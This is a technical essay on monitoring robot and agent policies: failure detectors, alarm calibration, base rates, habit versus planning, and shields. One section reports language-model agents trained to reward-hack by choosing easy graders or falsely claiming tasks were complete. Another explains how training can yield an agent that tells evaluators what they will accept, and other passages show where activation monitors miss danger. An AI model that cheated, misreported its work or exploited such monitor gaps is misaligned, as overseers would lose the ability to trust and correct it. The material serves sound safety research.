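Most detectors for vision-language-action models learn to recognise activations that tend to occur in failed runs, rather than to identify a belief or a goal. *SAFE* (2025) trains small networks to do this from the last layer of three policies, including OpenVLA and π0. Training requires only a record of whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong, and the detector adds less than a millisecond per step.

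On simulated tasks absent from its training, the detector scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 77 or 78 per cent of the time, depending on the version. The best method without a trained detector network did so about 74 per cent of the time. In one run on a real robot, the detector raised the alarm only after an object had slipped out of the gripper.

Podolinsky and colleagues count only alarms raised by the time the mistake becomes apparent. They also leave everything after that moment out of the training data, so that their detector learns what precedes a failure. Detection in time was 24 to 50 per cent worse on the larger set of simulated tasks with other ways of labelling the failed runs.

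They compared detectors by the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. On tasks that required a new skill, their detector averaged 39 per cent and a version of SAFE averaged 30 per cent. On a real robot arm doing new tasks, the advantage nearly disappeared, with averages of 26 and 25 per cent, and most failures came without a timely warning.

### Setting the threshold

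A detector checks the robot many times in each run, and the chance of a false alarm during the run rises with each check. If each of 100 checks had an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, 87 per cent of successful runs would trigger at least one. Engineers therefore set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate per run.

One method takes the highest score from each of n successful runs and sorts these from lowest to highest. For a false alarm rate of at most α, it uses the score in position

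k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 80 successful runs and a limit of 20 per cent, k is 65, so the threshold is the 65th lowest of the 80 scores. SAFE and *FailureSpot* (2026) instead use a threshold that changes during the run, because scores vary even when nothing is wrong. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) calculates two scores and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold, which catches more failures but produces the false alarms of both.

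These methods limit false alarms but do not guarantee that the detector catches any failures. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate for both false alarms and detection, and their method gives no threshold if the data cannot support both targets at once. The table compares it with the method based on highest scores. The target for both methods was at most 20 per cent false alarms, and the method of Podolinsky and colleagues had the further target of catching at least 35 per cent of failures in time.

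| Calibration | Familiar tasks: false alarms | Familiar tasks: caught in time | New tasks: false alarms | New tasks: caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both targets | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| False alarms only | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |

The guarantees assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs. On new tasks, calibrating for false alarms alone produced nearly twice as many false alarms as intended. Calibrating for both targets worked better, but it gave a threshold in only 7 of 14 experiments, and those 7 were probably the easier ones.

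### Combining internal signals with the situation

Whether an internal state is dangerous depends on what the agent can do at that moment. *VLA-Scope* (2026) partly accounts for the situation by combining a robot policy's activations and actions with a measure of how unfamiliar the initial scene and instruction are. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) studies the problem in language-model agents that do household tasks in a text-based world.

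Researchers added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete. They then trained versions of the model Qwen on data containing different proportions of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the task intends. A classifier used each version's activations to score every step for reward hacking, from 0 to 1.

The version with the highest average score, 0.97, cheated in 1.9 per cent of steps. Another version, trained on a mixture of hacking and harmless examples, had an average score of 0.89 and cheated in 45 per cent of steps. A monitor that ranked the two by this score would have ranked the less dangerous version higher.

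Wilhelm and Kao tried to predict whether the next action would be bad, defined broadly to include invalid or counterproductive moves. A monitor that flagged the riskiest fifth of steps by the activation score alone would catch 19.7 per cent of bad actions, no better than flagging steps at random. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next word and facts about the situation, such as the previous action and whether there was a chance to cheat, raised this to 30.6 per cent.

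The activation score alone caught 67.9 per cent of cheating, and the full combination caught 60.3 per cent. On a measure that covers all thresholds, the full combination did about as well as the activation score, and activations plus uncertainty did best. The situation therefore helped much more with bad actions in general than with cheating.

Cheating was rare, at 184 of 7,322 steps. Only about 1 in 12 of the flagged steps would have led to cheating, even with 67.9 per cent of cheating caught.

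### Why most alarms can be false

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common danger is. If a share π of episodes is dangerous, and the monitor detects a share d of these and raises false alarms in a share f of safe episodes, Bayes' rule gives

P(danger | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one delivery in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of dangerous deliveries and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of safe ones. In 100,000 deliveries, it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises 1,998 false alarms. Only about 4.5 per cent of its alarms (95 of 2,093) are real.

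Better detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only slightly, to 4.8 per cent if the monitor caught every dangerous delivery. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

Podolinsky and colleagues use the same formula to show that if at most 20 per cent of successful runs trigger an alarm and at least 35 per cent of failures are caught in time, then at least about 71 per cent of alarms are real. This guaranteed share is high because more than half of their runs failed. If one run in 1,000 failed, the guaranteed share would be only about 0.2 per cent at the same rates.

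An alarm with a 4.5 per cent chance of being real can still justify stopping the robot if the harm this would prevent is at least 22 times as great as the disruption it would cause. Shutting down the whole fleet would need stronger evidence, such as an alarm from a second monitor. If two monitors had these error rates and their errors were independent, about 69 per cent of the alarms raised by both would be real. Two probes trained on the same simulated corridors would probably share many errors, so the improvement would be smaller.

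### Asking the agent what it knows

Engineers could train the robot to answer questions such as "Is the corridor closed?" instead of reading its beliefs from activations. The problem of training an agent to report its beliefs honestly, including on matters people cannot check, is called eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues prove that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution.

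Suppose an evaluator grades the robot's answers using a corridor camera. The reward is 1 if an answer matches the evaluator's best guess given what the camera shows, and 0 otherwise. An honest robot answers with the state of the corridor it considers most likely, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer it predicts the evaluator will accept.

If the evaluator is always right during training, a sufficiently capable and well-informed robot earns the full reward with either strategy, so nobody can tell from the rewards which one it has learned. If a trolley later blocks the camera's view of the barrier, the honest robot may answer "closed" while the simulator answers "open". Friedl and colleagues prove that training may therefore produce the simulator if the method does not favour one capable agent over another. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, honest answers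 lose reward, and every agent that earns the maximum is a simulator.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and each question asks for the value of one of them.
- The agent is never mistaken about its own observations.
- The agent acts optimally in every training condition.
- The evaluator's best guess is wrong in at least one condition that training did not include.
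- The training method depends only on the agent's behaviour and is indifferent between agents that perform equally well.

The last assumption matters most in practice. Real training methods favour some networks over others, for example simpler ones, so they may produce an honest agent more often than not. The theorem rules out certainty about whether the agent is honest, but it gives no probability for either outcome.

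It does not cover probes, but they can have a similar problem. If people label recordings "open" or "closed" from the corridor camera, a probe may learn to predict what the camera would show. The probe would then output "open" when the trolley blocks the camera, even if the robot's own sensors had detected the barrier.

Friedl and colleagues leave open whether developers could avoid the result by using readings of the agent's internal states as feedback. But training a policy against such readings can make them less reliable.

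## Habitual control and what a monitor cannot read from it

A monitor can read only the beliefs, goals and plans that an agent has. If the delivery robot turns into the closed corridor because it has always turned at that junction, its network may contain no plan to enter the corridor and no expectation about what happens inside. Psychologists faced a similar question about whether animals act from habit or from a plan. They could not read the animals' internal states, so they devised a behavioural test.

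### The devaluation test

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. In a later test where the lever delivered nothing, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

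Withholding the food was essential because, if pressing had still produced it, the rats could have learned from experience that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without it, they had to combine two facts they had learned separately: that the lever produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. Behaviour that changes in this way is called goal-directed. An animal that keeps working for a food it no longer wants is acting out of habit.

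Adams and Dickinson's rats were therefore not acting out of habit, but rats often do after longer training. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed less after devaluation and extensively trained rats did not. Even extensively trained rats remained sensitive to devaluation when they had learned two different actions for two different foods.

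The same animal can also be habitual in one action and goal-directed in the next. In some experiments, extensively trained rats kept pressing the lever for a devalued food but became less willing to go to the tray where it arrived. The evidence about the tray is weaker, since in one of the main experiments the effect was significant only when the researchers combined several groups of rats. If robots are similar, a test at one junction is little evidence of whether the robot acts from habit at the next.

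The effect of long training is also less reliable in people. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that more repetition made responses feel more automatic to the participants, but did not make the responses less sensitive to devaluation. It suggests that laboratory training may be too short to form measurable habits, which may take weeks or months of repetition.

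### Stored values and habits without values

Daw and colleagues explain the two kinds of behaviour as two ways of estimating the value of an action. A planner works out step by step where each action leads and what the final outcome is worth. A learner can instead store a single number for each action in each situation, called a Q-value in reinforcement learning, which summarizes how much reward has followed in the long run. If a rat relies on stored values, its value for pressing the lever contains no information about food pellets, so an aversion to pellets cannot change that value until the rat has new experience of pressing.

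Suppose the delivery robot makes two choices on each trip to a laboratory. It turns into a corridor and then enters the laboratory at the far end. A delivery there used to be worth 1. The laboratory has now closed, so a delivery is worth 0. A planner that receives this news revises its estimate for both choices to 0 before it moves. An agent that relies on stored values has to make the trip and learn from the result:

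V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the stored value of entering the laboratory, r is the reward and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, each wasted trip reduces V by a tenth, leaving 0.9ⁿ of its original value after n trips, or about 0.35 after ten. The stored value of the turn falls more slowly, because each trip moves it only a tenth of the way towards the stored value of entering, which is still too high. After n trips, 0.9ⁿ(1 + n/9) of the turn's original value remains, or about 0.74 after ten.

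| Wasted trips | Planner's estimate | Stored value of entering | Stored value of turning | Strength of a value-free habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

If another route had a value of 0.5, the robot would make the wrong turn 17 times before switching, assuming it is still learning. The weights of a deployed policy normally stay fixed, in which case the stored value would remain at 1 no matter how many times the robot made the wrong turn.

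Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever estimate is more certain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so it should dominate early in training. But each step of planning adds some error, and after long training the stored value may be more reliable for an action several steps from the reward. This would explain why lever pressing becomes habitual before going to the tray does.

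The last column of the table comes from a rival account. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, point out that psychologists traditionally understood a habit as an action triggered directly by a stimulus, with no estimate of its value. In their model, an action becomes habitual because the animal has taken it recently and often. A simple version of the rule for the strength h of the action just taken is

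h ← h + α(1 − h)

and the strengths of the alternatives shrink in proportion. Reward does not appear in the rule. A fully formed habit therefore stays at full strength through all 20 wasted trips, and weakens only if something makes the robot do something else at that junction. Both accounts predict that a well-trained rat will go on pressing, so the devaluation test cannot decide between them.

Recordings from mice support the idea that value-free learning exists. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a sound was mostly low or high. In one part of the brain, a dopamine signal accompanied the mice's movements and shrank as their choices became predictable. It grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual sound, but did not respond significantly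 when a reward was larger or smaller than expected. Stimulating dopamine release there made the mice more likely to repeat the choice they had just made when they next heard the same sound. However, modelling indicates that a mouse could not learn from this signal alone which choice earns a reward, so the signal must work alongside a system that learns from value.

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) found that making a choice more often during training strengthened the habit, and that this effect had little relation to measures of habit based on value.

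Behaviour cloning resembles the value-free account. For a policy that chooses among discrete actions, each update raises the score of the demonstrated action in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the policy gave that action. This is an error in predicting the action, the same kind of error that Greenstreet and colleagues measured. But a cloned policy isn't necessarily habitual. If the demonstrators planned their routes, a network might learn to plan too, because planning helps it predict their choices.

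### What is left to read

A policy that never computes the consequences of its actions contains no forecast of harm, so a monitor cannot read one, even with better probes. An agent's competence does not show that it must contain such a forecast. Richens and colleagues' proof that capable agents contain world models does not cover agents whose goals must be achieved immediately after the first action.

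A monitor may still be able to read other states. As the delivery robot reaches the junction, the monitor might read that the robot represents the corridor as closed, that it assigns a stored value of 0.86 to turning into it, and that its next action is to turn. A value-free policy would have no such value, only a probability for each action. A high probability would show that the association was strong, but not that the robot expected a good result.

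The monitor can infer from "closed" and "turn in" that the robot will meet the barrier, although nothing in the robot represents this. But it can infer only consequences that its designers thought of, and it gets much less warning than it would from a planned route. If the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and chooses an action five times a second, reading the next action gives 30 centimetres of warning.

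Finding no dangerous plan is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. The agent may be about to do harm without a plan, or the probe may have failed to find the plan.

The toy agent from the earlier discussion of redirecting a search shows how hard these cases are to tell apart. It was a transformer with about 5 million weights that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. A researcher trained linear probes on its activations to predict goals such as the next item it would gather or craft. The probes were accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, because the scene and the agent's inventory usually made the next step obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

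Changing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on single tasks, such as killing cows or making torches, and copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original agent as good at the new task as the retrained copy. When it was given the weights for two tasks, it generally pursued both.

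The researcher interprets the agent as having reflexes tied to particular goals, which training can strengthen or weaken, but no long-range reasoning that could be directed at an arbitrary goal. If this is right, what the agent pursues depends on weights that stay the same from moment to moment, so a monitor that looked for a current goal in the activations would find none. The failure of the probes is less conclusive, because in Sokoban, probes for the direction of movement at each square found a plan even though probes for a list of future actions found little.

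### Plans that learned preferences override

Even when a network computes the consequences of its actions, something else may determine which action it takes. Jenner and colleagues showed that the chess network Leela looks ahead, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports many puzzles in which Leela finds the winning move and then plays another.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found these cases by applying the network's output stage to its activations after each of its 15 layers. This gives the move that the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the right move but the final output did not, and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. All of these puzzles suit look-ahead, so the counts do not measure how often later layers replace a right move with a wrong one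 in ordinary play.

Look-ahead still worked in the puzzles that Leela got wrong. A probe could predict the third move of the winning line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Patching the square where that move ends still affected the probability of the right first move. In 97.0 per cent of cases, Leela's value head, a separate output that predicts who will win, rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move Leela chose.

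Sacrifices featured in 87.3 per cent of the winning lines, but Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers found that the later layers increasingly favour cautious play, meaning moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test whether this preference caused the errors, they shifted the activations at one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles.

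In another set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than remove an obstacle to a solution already found. Across the whole set, the network newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it used to solve.

Leela was not trained to make these mistakes. The network learns to match the results of a search through possible moves, and when the researchers ran that search on the puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its effort went to the right move. The preference for quiet moves probably developed because it works in most games, and then carried over to positions where it doesn't. In that respect it resembles a habit, although nobody yet knows how the network implements it.

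The danger for a monitor is that it may read a plan the agent does not carry out. If the delivery robot had a similar fault, a monitor might read a good route around the closed corridor from a middle layer just before the robot turned into that corridor. Reading closer to the output would not fully solve this, because in 63.4 per cent of the puzzles the right move still ranked first until the last step of the last layer. A monitor should therefore compare the decoded plan with the action the policy outputs, and treat a mismatch as a warning.

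The monitor could also use the value head as the researchers did, to compare the position after the chosen move with the positions after the alternatives. In chess, the rules determine those positions, but a robot would need a world model to predict them.

### Slow reasoners and fast controllers

In many recent robots, a large network interprets the scene and the instruction, and a smaller one moves the body. In Figure's Helix, a 2025 system for humanoid robots, the large network ("System 2") updates 7 to 9 times a second and the smaller one ("System 1") 200 times a second, so the smaller network issues about 25 commands for every output of the large one.

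Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) describes a version with a third layer. System 2 turns an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter" into vectors that represent goals. System 1 combines these with camera images, touch and joint positions to produce target positions for the whole body, still 200 times a second. System 0 keeps the robot balanced and turns the targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second. System 0 is a network of 10 million weights that learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement and from practice in simulation.

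System 0 receives only the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base. It gets no camera images, so it cannot represent a person standing in the way or predict a collision with one. A monitor would have to look for that information in the layers above it.

In psychology, System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking, but the fast part of a robot can be named System 1 without being habitual. Helix 02's System 1 receives nearly everything the robot senses and may compute some consequences of its movements. Only tests like those on rats and Sokoban networks could establish whether it computes them.

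The slow part is the natural place to read a goal, but its output is usually hard to interpret. The 2025 survey *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* observes that models with this two-part design produce no human-readable intermediate output, unlike designs that pass on a written subtask. A monitor therefore needs probes for the vectors that pass between the two parts.

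Those vectors can also be out of date. *UniFS* (2026) gives typical rates of 1 to 5 updates a second for the slow part and 20 to 50 for the fast part, and warns that a large gap between the two rates leaves the fast part working from an old interpretation of the scene. If the slow part updates once a second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres between updates of the slow part.

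How much the fast part can correct in the meantime depends on its inputs. In *LaST0* (2026), the slow part runs only at intervals, but the fast part receives a new camera image at every step. The humanoid in *LeVERB* (2025) has a slow part that runs 10 times a second and a fast part that runs 50 times a second, but only the slow part receives images. If someone steps in front of that robot, the fast part cannot react until the slow part has processed a new image.

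Robots of this kind still often fail in unfamiliar places. Figure tested the next version, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes where it had collected no data, and Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the robot completed 56 per cent of its trials. A monitor that read only the slow part might find the right goal in many of the failures, because the fast part can mishandle the towel even when the goal is right.

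### Devaluation tests for trained policies

Engineers could look for habits before they deploy a robot. A test for the delivery robot might run as follows:

1. The robot makes its usual deliveries to the laboratory until it performs them reliably.
2. Somewhere away from the junction, it receives a notice that the laboratory has closed and that its packages should go to the pharmacy.
3. The engineers place it before the junction and record where it turns, without letting it reach either destination.
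4. They repeat the test from the same starting state, but with a notice about an unrelated room.

The last step is the control. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* uses a similar control, testing each mouse once after it has filled up on the flavour it worked for and once after it has filled up on another. Robots allow a cleaner comparison, because engineers can copy the policy and its memory exactly and change only the notice.

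If the robot turns towards the laboratory in both runs, it may be acting out of habit, or it may have failed to process the notice. For example, the π0.5 policy usually carried out tasks that Grant and colleagues told it not to do, and it may not have processed the word "not". A probe for the content of the notice would help to distinguish the two explanations. Some policies have no input for such a notice, so engineers would have to change something visible instead, such as the sign on the laboratory door.

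*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes actions that persist after a weak devaluation but not after a strong one. A robot that ignores a small delay on its usual route might still respond when the route becomes useless.

Passing the test does not show that the robot computes consequences. If its training included thousands of closure notices, it may have learned to turn right whenever it receives one, which is a habit with a more complicated trigger. Engineers can make this explanation less likely by testing the robot on combinations of notices and places that were not in its training.

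Tests also have to cover many situations, since an agent can be habitual in one and not in another. If a robot passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Even that limit applies only to situations like those tested.

### Simulating the consequences

Running a copy of the policy in a simulator works well for habitual agents, because the simulator needs only the policy's actions and computes the consequences that the policy does not. The copy turns into the simulated corridor out of the same habit and reaches the simulated barrier, so the monitor can stop the real robot in time.

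However, the simulator has to include the barrier. If its map shows an open corridor, the copy will drive through. The simulator also has to produce the kind of input that the policy was trained on. Chung and colleagues point out that this makes the method hard to use with real cameras, because the simulator would have to predict whole images.

Errors also accumulate. If each simulated step had an independent 1 per cent chance of departing from reality in some important way, only 37 per cent of 100-step simulations would stay accurate to the end. For a controller that acts 200 times a second, 100 steps cover only half a second, and a ten-second forecast needs 2,000 steps.

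### Shields

A shield, which blocks or changes dangerous actions before the robot carries them out, works the same way whether the cause is a habit, a false belief or a wrong goal. In its strictest form, it allows an action a in state s only if

Next(s, a) ⊆ Safe

where Next(s, a) contains every state that could follow. Safe contains the states that are harmless now and from which the robot can always choose some action that keeps it in Safe. The second condition makes the shield act while the robot can still stop.

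For the delivery robot, the calculation can be simple. At speed v, with a reaction delay t and a braking deceleration b, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2b)

At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres. The shield has to start braking before the barrier is that close, so the 30 centimetres of warning from reading the next action would be too little on its own.

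A shield that has no information about the barrier will let the robot drive on. Shields also protect only against harms their designers specified. A shield against collisions would let the robot take a patient's medicine to the storeroom, since the robot would not hit anything on the way.

Blocking an action also does not change the policy that produced it. A robot with a habit of turning at a junction may try the same turn at the next step, and the shield will block it again, leaving the robot stuck. The shield therefore needs an alternative, such as handing control to a simpler program that takes a different route. That program has to be safe in the situation where it takes over.

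Stopping is not always safe either. A wheeled robot can brake and wait, but a humanoid that stops mid-step may fall on someone. In a design like Helix 02, a shield could replace the targets that System 1 sends and leave System 0 running to keep the robot upright.

The blocked actions are useful evidence. If the delivery robot has received the closure notice, its probes show "closed" and "pharmacy", and it still attempts the turn every time it reaches the junction, habit is a likely explanation. Engineers can then add that junction, with the corridor closed, to the next round of training.
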